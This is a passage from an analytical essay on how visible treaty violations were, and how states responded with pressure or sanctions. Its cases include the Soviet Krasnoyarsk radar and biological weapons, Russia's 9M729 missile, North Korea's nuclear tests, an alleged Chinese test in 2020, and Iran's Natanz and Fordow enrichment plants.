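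In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. That claim was hard to believe, because in November 1987 he had signed a memorandum on how to bargain over the radar.

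Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to American persistence, and some to Gorbachev's wish for better relations. Podvig and Woolf put more weight on both sides' desire for START. They also think the nature of the breach helped Washington present its case clearly, and that the public evidence helped persuade Moscow to give in. On either account, openness strengthened Washington's bargaining position against Moscow but did not create a coalition.

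### Sverdlovsk and Biopreparat

The germ-weapons programme was far larger. Its hub, Biopreparat, was officially a pharmaceutical agency. *Biohazard*, a memoir by Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy chief, describes facilities at more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such work but set up no inspectorate to detect it.

An accident gave outsiders their first real clue to the Soviet germ-weapons programme. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory called Compound 19. That October a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a brief report of a germ accident, and more detailed stories followed early in 1980. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted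 signals from spring 1979 and found roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the Soviet defence minister. This evidence was consistent with an accident at a weapons plant but did not prove one. The State Department disagreed with the other US agencies about whether the evidence showed that the site was still producing weapons.

Washington protested to Moscow on 17 March 1980, while the convention's members were holding a review conference in Geneva, and the press reported the complaint within a day. The Soviet foreign ministry replied on 20 March. According to the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Reply to Démarche on Sverdlovsk BW Incident* (1980), the ministry blamed infected meat, denied that there had been any quarantine, and accused the Americans of inventing a pretext to cast doubt on the convention, which gave other governments a reason to suspect the United States.

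Nobody could check either story, because Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time supporter of the ban, to look at its evidence. He was not convinced, because much of it was second-hand and an American professor who had been living in the city at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Meanwhile, the administration's other charge, about yellow rain, was losing support, which made its claims about Sverdlovsk less credible. In April 1988 Soviet scientists presented autopsy data at meetings in the United States, and Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible". That September the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) described the American evidence on both charges as "largely discredited".

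The accusation was correct, but in the eight years since it was made public, independent experts had become more doubtful of it. Repeating a charge that others cannot check does not gradually make it common knowledge, and here it gave critics time to find weaknesses in the evidence.

In late October 1989, the month of Shevardnadze's speech about the radar, Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had directed one of Biopreparat's leading institutes and could describe the programme first-hand. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, reports that the British quietly passed Pasechnik's account to Washington. President George H. W. Bush did not bring up the programme when he met Gorbachev at Malta in early December.

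After ten years of denial, officials in Moscow argued over how much to admit. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that exchanging information with the Americans would contradict Moscow's claims that it had never had biological weapons, and the ministry backed down.

The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. A few days later James Baker, the American secretary of state, handed Shevardnadze a paper on the subject in the back of a limousine, with only two interpreters present. Bush raised it privately with Gorbachev at Camp David in June. Shevardnadze's talking points for their next meeting, between him and Baker in August, still included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Long negotiations led to the first British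 and American visits to the sites in January 1991, and the visitors left more suspicious.

For more than two years, two governments had an insider's account of the breach and pursued it in private. Governments often do this to protect a source, and these two also had other business with Gorbachev. As far as Hoffman's account shows, the other members of the convention had only the old, disputed suspicion about Sverdlovsk, so they had no new reason to join in penalising the Soviet Union.

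After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to Bush in February 1992 that the American charges were true, and he said so publicly in May. Meselson's team travelled to Sverdlovsk that June and again in 1993. They found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from Compound 19. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in 1994, presented the team's evidence for other scientists to examine and concluded that an escape of anthrax from the military site had caused the epidemic.

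By then there was little point in a penalty, since Yeltsin had banned the programme and punishing him would have discouraged future confessions. In 1998, however, a Russian general responsible for biological defence still told a newspaper that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had been a natural epidemic or an act of sabotage.

### The smaller breach drew more pressure

The germ-weapons programme was a more serious breach than the radar but a less visible one, although seriousness and visibility often go together. The radar was of little use for defending Soviet territory. Wampler and Blanton report an estimate that Biopreparat's plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Yet for years the United States publicly made START conditional on resolving the radar dispute, and it set no such public condition for the germ weapons. Bush signed START in July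 1991, six months after the visits to the laboratories went badly.

This is fairly good evidence that visibility matters, but the timing weakens it. Reagan had little to lose in 1983 by embarrassing an ageing Soviet leadership. By the winter of 1989 the Berlin Wall had fallen, Germany's future was undecided, and Gorbachev was losing power at home. Bush might have kept quiet about Biopreparat even if he had had photographs that anyone could check.

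The radar case also casts doubt on the idea that a violator's confession leads to punishment. In October 1983 Reagan's national security adviser gave him an article by Senator Malcolm Wallop, now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). Following Iklé, Wallop argued that democratic politicians hesitate to act on a violation unless the violator admits it, because they doubt their evidence will persuade the public. In both Soviet cases the leadership had already decided to settle when it admitted the violation, and the pressure then eased. By 1990 Washington was privately willing to sign START once dismantling had made reasonable progress, and in 1992 it agreed in principle to let Russia turn the remains of the radar into a furniture factory.

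### Compliance commissions and the red box

Later treaties set up successors to the Standing Consultative Commission: the Special Verification Commission under the INF Treaty, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission under START, and the Bilateral Consultative Commission under the 2010 New START treaty. In each, delegations from the two countries exchange technical information and try to settle complaints. None of the commissions can rule that a party has broken the treaty or impose a penalty, so if talks fail, the remaining option is to leave the treaty.

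These bodies can be very flexible when both governments want them to be. START prohibited either side from adding warheads to an existing type of missile and required any new type to be visibly different from the old ones. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new missile, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally count as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. The two delegations agreed that a red-painted box on the front of the missile's container would be enough to tell the types apart.

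Both governments knew exactly what had happened, and each knew that the other knew. Washington apparently did not want a dispute, so it never raised the matter as a compliance concern, and the outcome was a coat of paint.

### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, and after that each side had to rely on its own satellites and sensors. The treaty did not ban sea-launched or air-launched missiles, and it allowed a country to test them over long distances from a fixed launcher on land.

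The American charge against the 9M729 depended on this exception. Washington concluded that Russia had first tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and had later tested it over shorter distances from the mobile launcher with which it entered service. Either set of tests alone might have been legal, but using the same missile in both was a breach, and Russia apparently denied having done so. Photographs could not establish the missile's range, as they could the direction the Krasnoyarsk radar faced.

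The information came out over more than five years, and NATO's public position hardened along the way:

| Date | What the United States disclosed | Allied position |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | It raised its concerns with Russia in diplomatic meetings | No joint public position |
| July 2014 | It publicly accused Russia, without naming the missile | In September NATO leaders urged Russia to comply, without finding a breach |
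| Late 2017 | It named the missile as the 9M729 | In July 2018 NATO leaders called a violation the "most plausible assessment" |
| November 2018 | It described how Russia had tested the missile | On 4 December NATO foreign ministers concluded that the missile violated the treaty |

The United States did not name the missile in its 2014 accusation, so its allies had little to investigate. Once it named the missile, allies with their own intelligence services knew what to look for, and all of them could ask Moscow about a particular weapon. The United States also shared its evidence with some allies, who supported its conclusion. The December 2018 statement then showed every member that the others also accepted the charge, which made it close to common knowledge within the alliance. Podvig and Woolf note that the United States never released the evidence to Russia or the public, so governments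 outside NATO still had to rely on the alliance's word.

The secrecy also made denial easy. Russia said it had never tested a ground-launched cruise missile to a prohibited range and that the United States had offered no evidence. Podvig and Woolf think it virtually certain that Moscow knew which missile Washington meant. But the Special Verification Commission did not formally discuss the matter until late 2016, and the two sides never agreed on the basic facts, although they had done so in the radar dispute.

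Russia responded with counter-charges. It complained that the United States used medium-range missiles as targets in missile defence tests, and that American armed drones were really cruise missiles. It also said that the American MK-41 launcher, which holds defensive interceptors on land, could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles as it does on ships. Washington rejected all three complaints. The Soviet Union had tried the same tactic in the 1980s, when it pointed to American radars in Greenland and England, but had little success. The counter-charges of the 2010s did more damage because Russia's own breach was harder to see than the Soviet one had been.

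President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, before the tests were publicly described in November and NATO made its finding in December. Better evidence may have brought the allies together, but the American decision also put pressure on them, because a divided alliance would have let Russia blame Washington for the treaty's end. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

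The allies imposed no joint economic sanctions afterwards, although the US Commerce Department had restricted exports to the missile's designer, Novator, and one other Russian firm in December 2017.

### Visibility and the rival explanations

Visibility helps to explain why states applied pressure over a militarily minor radar but stayed quiet about a vast weapons programme, and why NATO moved slowly from concern to a finding. It does not explain why none of the three breaches brought joint economic sanctions, including the radar, which members of Congress had visited and photographed.

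The form of the treaties may explain some of that. Only the parties could suspend or leave the ABM and INF treaties, so Washington could penalise Moscow alone, while its allies had no equivalent penalty. Washington could also withhold START, which Moscow wanted. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Biological Weapons Convention had many members and they did no better. Any of them could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Leaving the convention would have punished nobody, since the United States had renounced germ weapons in 1969 and did not want them back.

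Soviet and Russian power made every penalty riskier, but other states could still impose economic sanctions. The United States restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980 over the invasion of Afghanistan, two months before it complained about Sverdlovsk. In July 2014, the same month as the public accusation over the missile, the United States and the European Union imposed broad restrictions on Russian banks, oil technology and arms because of Ukraine. Many of the same governments faced the same powerful state in both disputes, but they jointly punished it over Ukraine and not over the missile. Russia had annexed Crimea openly, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of visibility, because the war in Ukraine also mattered far more to most Europeans than a disputed missile range.

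An explanation based on what the allies stood to gain or lose fits the radar case best, because the evidence was about as open as it could be and they still did not think the breach was worth a penalty. It also helps explain the missile case. The 9M729 threatened European cities more than American ones, but European governments also had the most to lose if the treaty collapsed, and a joint statement let them support Washington while giving up almost nothing. Withdrawal was a weak punishment. It freed the United States to build the same kind of missile, which was only restoration in Iklé's sense, and it freed Russia from a treaty it had already expressed reservations about, as Podvig and Woolf note.

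## Nuclear tests recorded worldwide and tests only alleged: North Korea and China

In the 1990s and early 2000s, the charges against North Korea's nuclear programme rested on laboratory samples and intelligence, and the UN Security Council imposed no sanctions over them. Between 2006 and 2017, North Korea carried out and announced six nuclear tests, which seismic stations around the world recorded. The Council unanimously imposed sanctions after each one. That agreement broke down in 2022, although the evidence was as open as before. In February 2026, the United States accused China of holding a secret nuclear test in 2020. This charge is much harder to check because the physical evidence the United States published was a faint tremor.

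### Plutonium samples and a uranium allegation

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. It told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium only once, in 1990. Plutonium slowly produces americium, which chemical separation removes, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples inspectors took pointed to several separations over several years. North Korea might therefore have had more plutonium than it declared, but nobody could tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

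The agency asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding the missing waste, and in February 1993 its board saw American satellite photographs of them. North Korea refused the inspections, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The board found it in non-compliance on 1 April. On 11 May the Security Council passed Resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. The United States proposed sanctions in June 1994 but dropped them after former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and negotiated a freeze.

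In October 2002 American diplomats said that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which Pyongyang denied. The next month the consortium that supplied North Korea with fuel oil under a 1994 agreement decided to suspend deliveries. Its board consisted of the United States, South Korea, Japan and the European Union. A suspected violation therefore brought a joint penalty, but it needed only four partners, and they lost almost nothing by stopping the oil. Small coalitions with little to lose can act on weaker evidence, as the sanctioning game predicts. The Security Council, by contrast, passed no resolution when the IAEA board reported North Korea to it in February 2003, even though Pyongyang had expelled inspectors and again declared that it was leaving the NPT.

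North Korea itself settled the question of whether it was enriching uranium in November 2010, when it showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant. The Security Council passed no new resolution in response to this either. An open breach was evidently not enough to make the Council act, so it must have been responding to something else about the nuclear tests.

### How any state can check a test

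The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It cannot enter into force until 44 listed states have ratified it, and nine have not, including the United States, China and North Korea. Its organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a monitoring network that detects vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the ocean and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. According to CTBTO (2026), 307 of the 337 planned facilities were working in February 2026. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, told the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* that 188 states have access to the data and that Russia hosts 32 of the facilities (Chernenko, 2026). A government that distrusts Washington can therefore have its own seismologists analyse the data.

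Checking an underground test takes several steps:

1. A station compares the strength of the latest vibrations with a longer running average and flags any sharp rise. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, explains that sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of sensors, so a station with 16 is ideally four times as sensitive as a station with one.
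2. Computers in Vienna search for a single place and time that would explain the signals at several stations, and analysts review the result.
3. Seismologists compare types of wave. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, which produces strong compressional waves, while rock slipping in an earthquake usually produces stronger shear waves, which move the ground from side to side.
4. A large chemical explosion looks much the same as a nuclear one on a seismometer. Nuclear explosions also produce radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep up through cracks in the rock, and stations downwind can detect it.

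North Korea's first test, on 9 October 2006, was small, with a magnitude of about 4.1 according to *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021). The network still recorded it, as it did the five later tests. A station in northern Canada also detected xenon from the first test about two weeks later.

The CTBTO collects and analyses these data, but the treaty leaves the final judgement about any event to its member states (Osugi, 2026, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*). All members can start from the same data.

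North Korea announced on 3 October 2006 that it would hold a nuclear test, and it announced the explosion on the day it took place. The Security Council imposed sanctions on 14 October, two days before Washington publicly confirmed that its air samples contained radioactive debris. The seismic record made the announcement believable, which in turn removed most of the doubt left by the weak signal. Because North Korea announced all six of its tests, its case does not show how the Council would have responded to seismic evidence of a test that the tester denied.

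### Six tests and six unanimous votes

The table below covers the six nuclear tests and the long-range launches that led to a new sanctions resolution or a veto. The Council had banned the launches because satellite rockets and long-range missiles share technology. Days are counted from the event to the vote or, for July 2017, from the first of two launches to the vote.

| Event | Resolution | Days | Vote | Main measures |
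|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | 1718 | 5 | 15–0 | Bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods; asset freezes |
| Nuclear test, 25 May 2009 | 1874 | 18 | 15–0 | Ban on all North Korean arms exports; inspection of suspicious cargo; limits on lending |
| Satellite launch, 12 December 2012 | 2087 | 41 | 15–0 | Existing sanctions extended to more officials and firms |
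| Nuclear test, 12 February 2013 | 2094 | 23 | 15–0 | Limits on banking and cash transfers linked to weapons |
| Nuclear test, 6 January 2016 | 2270 | 56 | 15–0 | Inspection of all cargo; bans on gold and rare earth exports; partial ban on coal and iron |
| Nuclear test, 9 September 2016 | 2321 | 82 | 15–0 | Annual cap on coal exports; ban on copper, nickel, silver and zinc exports |
| Intercontinental missile, 4 July 2017 | 2371 | 32 | 15–0 | Full ban on coal, iron, lead and seafood exports |
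| Nuclear test, 3 September 2017 | 2375 | 8 | 15–0 | Ban on textile exports and most new work permits; refined oil capped at 2 million barrels a year |
| Intercontinental missile, 29 November 2017 | 2397 | 23 | 15–0 | Refined oil cap cut to 500,000 barrels; North Korean workers abroad to go home by the end of 2019 |
| Intercontinental missile, 24 March 2022 | None | 63 | 13–2 (China and Russia vetoed) | Draft would have cut the oil caps by a quarter |

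All six nuclear tests were equally public, which led the Council to vote on sanctions each time, but it took between 5 and 82 days to respond, with an average of 32. Much of the delay came from bargaining between Washington and Beijing. China conducts most of North Korea's foreign trade, so it would bear most of the cost of a trade ban. The two slowest resolutions, both from 2016, were also the first to restrict North Korea's mineral exports.

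The measures also grew harsher partly because North Korea kept repeating the offence with larger weapons, so the first test, in 2006, is the best one to compare with the earlier charges. The Security Council unanimously imposed binding sanctions five days after that test, whereas it responded to the 1993 plutonium finding only with a request, on which two members abstained. The test's visibility probably explains part of this difference, but the test was also more alarming, and the Council had been losing patience with North Korea for years. Whether such sanctions stop weapons programmes is a separate statistical question.

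### Agreement ends among the permanent members

In Resolution 2397, adopted in December 2017, the Security Council decided that it would further restrict oil supplies to North Korea if the country held another nuclear test or launched another intercontinental missile. Agreeing on a response in advance should help governments trust one another to act. North Korea launched such a missile in March 2022 and announced it. When the United States proposed the oil cuts on 26 May, all ten elected members of the Council voted in favour, as did Britain and France. China and Russia vetoed the draft, the first time either had blocked sanctions on North Korea since the sanctions began in 2006. They did not deny the launch, but argued that more sanctions would do no good and would hurt ordinary people.

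The Council's 2017 promise failed partly because of its wording. A missile launch triggered only a new vote, and any permanent member could veto the penalty. If the penalty had been automatic, China and Russia would have needed a majority to stop it.

The interests of the permanent members had also changed. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and its relations with the West had collapsed. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026), the American under secretary of state for arms control, complained that the five permanent members no longer shared the position they once had on North Korea's weapons. He said Moscow had since allied with Pyongyang and now called the nuclear programme a "closed issue".

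Russia then removed much of the UN's ability to monitor whether states were applying the existing sanctions. Since 2009, a Panel of Experts that included members from China and Russia had investigated breaches and reported to the Security Council. By early 2024, it was looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for use in Ukraine. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal on 28 March 2024, while 13 Council members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions remained binding on every UN member.

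Eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) as a replacement outside the UN in October 2024, according to FCDO's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report*. They are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and five European countries. The team reported on North Korean cyber activity in October 2025. Its latest report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), came out on 16 September 2026 and concerns the workers who should have gone home by the end of 2019.

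The team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans are still working in at least 17 countries, and that they earned the government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. It places 20,000 to 70,000 of them in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, where some build military drones and others hold student visas that disguise their work. Both countries had voted for the ban on these workers. The Council's members were therefore less committed to the sanctions than their unanimous votes in 2017 suggested, and compliance weakened where it was most burdensome.

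These findings are harder to check than a seismic record. The team relies on open sources and information from its member governments, and it acknowledges that it could not independently verify everything in the media reports it used. Its upper estimate of the number of workers is almost three times the lower one. It did, however, notify 35 countries before publication, giving them a chance to respond. Khaleej Times' *North Korea rejects sanctions pressure, vows to defend ties with other countries* (2026) records that North Korea accused the team of fabricating the report. The old panel was slower and its members often disagreed, but when Chinese and Russian experts had accepted a finding, Beijing and Moscow could not easily dismiss it as a Western accusation.

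The smaller group can still coordinate penalties among friendly states. On 12 October 2026 the EU sanctioned North Koreans and Russian entities that it accused of contributing to Pyongyang's weapons programmes. Reddy (2026), in *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*, reports that these sanctions were part of a package of 1,569 designations aimed mainly at Russia's arms industry. Later that month 11 countries and the EU issued a joint statement welcoming new American, Australian and EU measures over cyber activity and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). The states imposing these sanctions had little trade with North Korea left to cut off, so their coordinated measures put far less pressure on it than a Chinese restriction on oil would.

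### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

DiNanno made the charge against China at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026, in the same speech that quoted Iklé's 1961 article. He said China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He also said it had hidden its activities by "decoupling", which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that much less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock as vibration.

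The same day, the CTBTO replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question, and that the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (CTBTO, 2026). On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. He placed it at Lop Nur, China's old test site, and saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. The CTBTO then confirmed that it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart at 09:18 universal time, far below the 500-tonne level, and said that their cause could not be established from these data alone. Its two statements are compatible, since a recorded event need not have the features of a nuclear test. But Osugi found it unclear why the organisation had not mentioned the events in its first statement.

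NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, independently examined the signal and estimated its size at 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they would be after an explosion. However, small earthquakes can look the same when only one good station records them. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Ben Dando, the institute's head of seismology, told NPR that the evidence was not "really strong" (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

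Decoupling makes the size of the event hard to interpret. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which found that a salt cavity had reduced the apparent yield of one test by a factor of 70, and that a cavity in hard rock like Lop Nur's might reduce it by a factor of 20 to 40. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from a German foreign policy institute, applies the rock figures to an American estimate of 10 tonnes to get a true yield of 200 to 400 tonnes, which it argues would be too large for the experiments the treaty allows. But that yield follows only if China used a cavity, which is part of what the United States needs to prove. Without one, 10 tonnes is within the range of a chemical explosion. In September 2026, the United States set off 16 tonnes of chemical explosive underground in Nevada to practise detecting decoupled tests.

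SWP also suggests that the second tremor was the cavity collapsing, in which case both tremors should have come from the same place. The coordinates the CTBTO published work out to about 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts both tremors well over 100 kilometres from the test site. With so few recordings, the true locations are uncertain, so these distances do not disprove the theory, but they give a sceptical government a reasonable objection.

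Better analysis may lower the detection limit. Seismologists can search for weak signals by comparing new recordings with recordings of known events nearby, which Kitov says makes detection about ten times as sensitive. Kitov applied this method to three days of recordings from a region about 750 kilometres across that includes Lop Nur. He found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. The CTBTO's reviewed bulletin listed only one, which was too strong to be the alleged test. Twenty of the 30 happened between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggests that most came from mines and other industry. The disputed tremors also happened within those hours. An analyst still needs to review the computer-generated list, which does not identify any of the events as a nuclear test.

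The delay of more than five years also ruled out a check for radioactive xenon. The isotope that monitoring stations rely on most loses half its radioactivity in about five days, so they could no longer detect it in 2026. No one had announced finding radioactive traces from 2020 either. International inspectors could still search the site for longer-lasting evidence, but the treaty provides for inspections only once it is in force, which still requires ratification by the United States and China, among other conditions. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising such an inspection in Namibia.

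China called the accusation groundless and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump's announcement in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries made that argument more plausible. Eleven days after the speech, *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish institute PISM, noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge. In August SWP advised Germany to take the charge seriously but assess the evidence itself, and to press China for more openness. SWP did not propose sanctions.

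Governments had reacted differently when China tested openly. The United Nations' *Delegates at Disarmament Conference Regret Chinese Nuclear Test, Urge Restraint* (1996) records that New Zealand and Switzerland were among the states that publicly expressed regret over China's test of 8 June 1996 and asked it to stop. Japan had already frozen most of its grant aid to China the year before over earlier tests, but no broad coalition imposed sanctions. China's veto rules out Security Council measures, and its economy is now far larger than it was in 1996, so proof of a test in 2020 might have brought no joint penalty either. The weak evidence had the more limited effect of letting allies avoid saying whether they believed the United States.

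The United States has since sought talks with China. Officials from the two countries have informally discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* quotes a source who attributes the idea to the Chinese side. The United States has also proposed placing radiation and seismic sensors, according to Kommersant (2026), summarising *The Wall Street Journal*. Sensors close to a test site could detect explosions far below 500 tonnes. But if only the two governments received the readings, other states would still have to decide which government to believe.

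## Iran's concealed enrichment plants and the sanctions that followed

Enriching uranium means raising the share of one isotope, uranium-235, from under 1 per cent to a few per cent for power reactors or about 90 per cent for bombs. The same machines, fast-spinning centrifuges, can do both, so governments worry most about plants that inspectors do not visit. Iran began building two enrichment plants in secret. An exile group exposed the first, at Natanz, in 2002, and the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the second, at Fordow, in 2009. A third dispute came to a head in 2025, over traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared. UN sanctions followed each time, and sooner each time:

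| Disclosure | UN sanctions | Interval | Security Council vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, 14 August 2002 | Resolution 1737, 23 December 2006 | 4 years, 4 months | 15–0 |
| Fordow, 25 September 2009 | Resolution 1929, 9 June 2010 | 257 days | 12–2, with 1 abstention |
| IAEA finding, 12 June 2025 | Old sanctions restored, 27 September 2025 | 107 days | None needed |

Sanctions came faster mainly because the Security Council already had a set of Iran sanctions to extend by 2009, and because the old sanctions returned automatically in 2025. Better proof explains little of the change in speed.

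### Natanz

In August 2002 the political wing of the Mujahideen-e-Khalq (MEK), an armed Iranian opposition group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. An American research institute published commercial satellite images of the site that December, and the head of the IAEA visited in February 2003.

The plant did not in itself prove a breach, because the rules Iran then followed required it to give the IAEA design details only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Inspectors later found breaches. Iran had imported uranium from China in 1991 without declaring it, and had tested centrifuges with some of it at a workshop in Tehran. Iran had admitted both by November 2003.

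The IAEA board waited almost two years to formally find Iran in non-compliance, because Britain, France and Germany had persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment while they negotiated. In August 2005 Iran restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment. On 24 September the board made the finding by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, largely over conduct that inspectors had reported in 2003.

Russia and China had abstained earlier, but in February 2006 they voted to report Iran to the Security Council, according to Critical Threats, an American research project. In the meantime, Iran's behaviour had changed more than the evidence against it. *Russia and the Iranian Nuclear Program* (Parker, 2012) describes a Russian offer in November 2005 to enrich uranium for Iran on Russian soil, which would have kept the matter away from the Council. Iran dismissed the offer and resumed enrichment research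 at Natanz in January 2006.

The Council first demanded that Iran suspend enrichment and threatened sanctions if it refused. Iran had announced in April that it was enriching uranium, and it continued to do so. Resolution 1737 then banned the supply of enrichment and missile technology and froze the assets of ten companies and twelve people. It exempted the power reactor that Russia was building at Bushehr. The Council was therefore punishing Iran more for openly defying its demand than for hiding Natanz. It added further sanctions in March 2007 and March 2008.

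### Who knew about Fordow

Inspectors at Natanz would notice if Iran tried to make bomb material there, so Western intelligence services looked for a second plant. They found one inside a mountain near the city of Qom. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, compared with 54,000 planned for Natanz. According to the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, 3,000 centrifuges were too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make material for roughly one bomb a year.

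American intelligence had been tracking the site since at least 2006, the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported. Officials explained who had learned of it, and when, in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009):

- The United States, Britain and France shared their intelligence with one another from the beginning. Barack Obama heard about the plant as president-elect.
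- In the summer of 2009 the three countries' intelligence services began preparing a joint presentation for the IAEA.
- On Monday 21 September Iran sent the IAEA a vague letter about a "pilot-scale enrichment plant".
- On Wednesday 23 September Obama told the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, at a meeting in New York. Obama had already met China's president, Hu Jintao, and discussed Iran at length without mentioning the plant.
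- On Thursday 24 September the three services briefed the IAEA in Vienna.
- On Friday 25 September Obama, Gordon Brown and Nicolas Sarkozy announced the discovery at a summit in Pittsburgh. American officials began giving Russia, China and Germany the technical details.

A few governments had shared knowledge of the plant for about three years, apparently without telling Russia and China, whose votes they would need. Hibbs (2012) writes in *Intel Inside* that the news surprised Moscow.

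Officials gave two reasons for waiting so long. A tunnel in the early stages of construction could have many uses, so they held back until the building work matched their other intelligence. The United States had invaded Iraq six years earlier over weapons that did not exist, and officials had learned that such accusations needed to be credible, so they also wanted a very strong case.

The three leaders disclosed the plant that week because of Iran's letter. American officials believed Iran had learned that the plant was no longer secret and was declaring it to protect itself. The Daily Beast, summarising a Politico report, said Obama had not wanted to go public before talks with Iran on 1 October, but the official Q&A says Washington had always planned to disclose the plant early in any talks. Both accounts are consistent with Washington having prepared its presentation and then having to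 give it sooner than it wanted. If the three leaders had stayed silent, other governments might have first learned of Fordow from a routine declaration.

Iran had acknowledged the plant, and inspectors who visited in late October confirmed its size. The remaining dispute was over whether Iran had been legally required to declare it earlier. A rule known as modified Code 3.1 requires a state to tell the IAEA about a nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran had accepted the rule in 2003 but announced in March 2007 that it would no longer follow it. The IAEA replied that no state could drop the rule on its own, and American officials added that construction had begun before March 2007, while Iran still accepted the rule.

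Some writers also doubted that Iran meant to hide the plant. An article on Common Dreams (2012) argued that Iran must have known the United States was watching the site, because the MEK had publicly pointed to it in December 2005, and so could not have hoped to enrich uranium there in secret. This argument does not address Iran's failure to declare the plant.

### Did the disclosure move Russia?

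In Pittsburgh, Medvedev quickly called the plant "a source of serious concern", which The Moscow Times described as bringing Moscow closer to the Western view. On 27 November, nine weeks after the announcement, Russia and China supported an IAEA board resolution calling for Iran to stop building at Fordow. Their support is the best evidence that disclosure changed minds, although the resolution carried no penalty.

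But Russia's attitude had begun to change before the announcement. Parker traces the shift to late 2008, when Moscow showed signs of reconsidering a contract to sell Iran the S-300, a long-range air defence system that would have made Iranian nuclear sites harder to bomb. Obama was also offering Russia better relations under a policy called the "reset". American officials presented Medvedev's openness to sanctions in September 2009 as a success for their diplomacy, but he spoke at about the time he learned of the plant, so one cannot tell from his remarks whether the diplomacy or the news of the plant influenced him.

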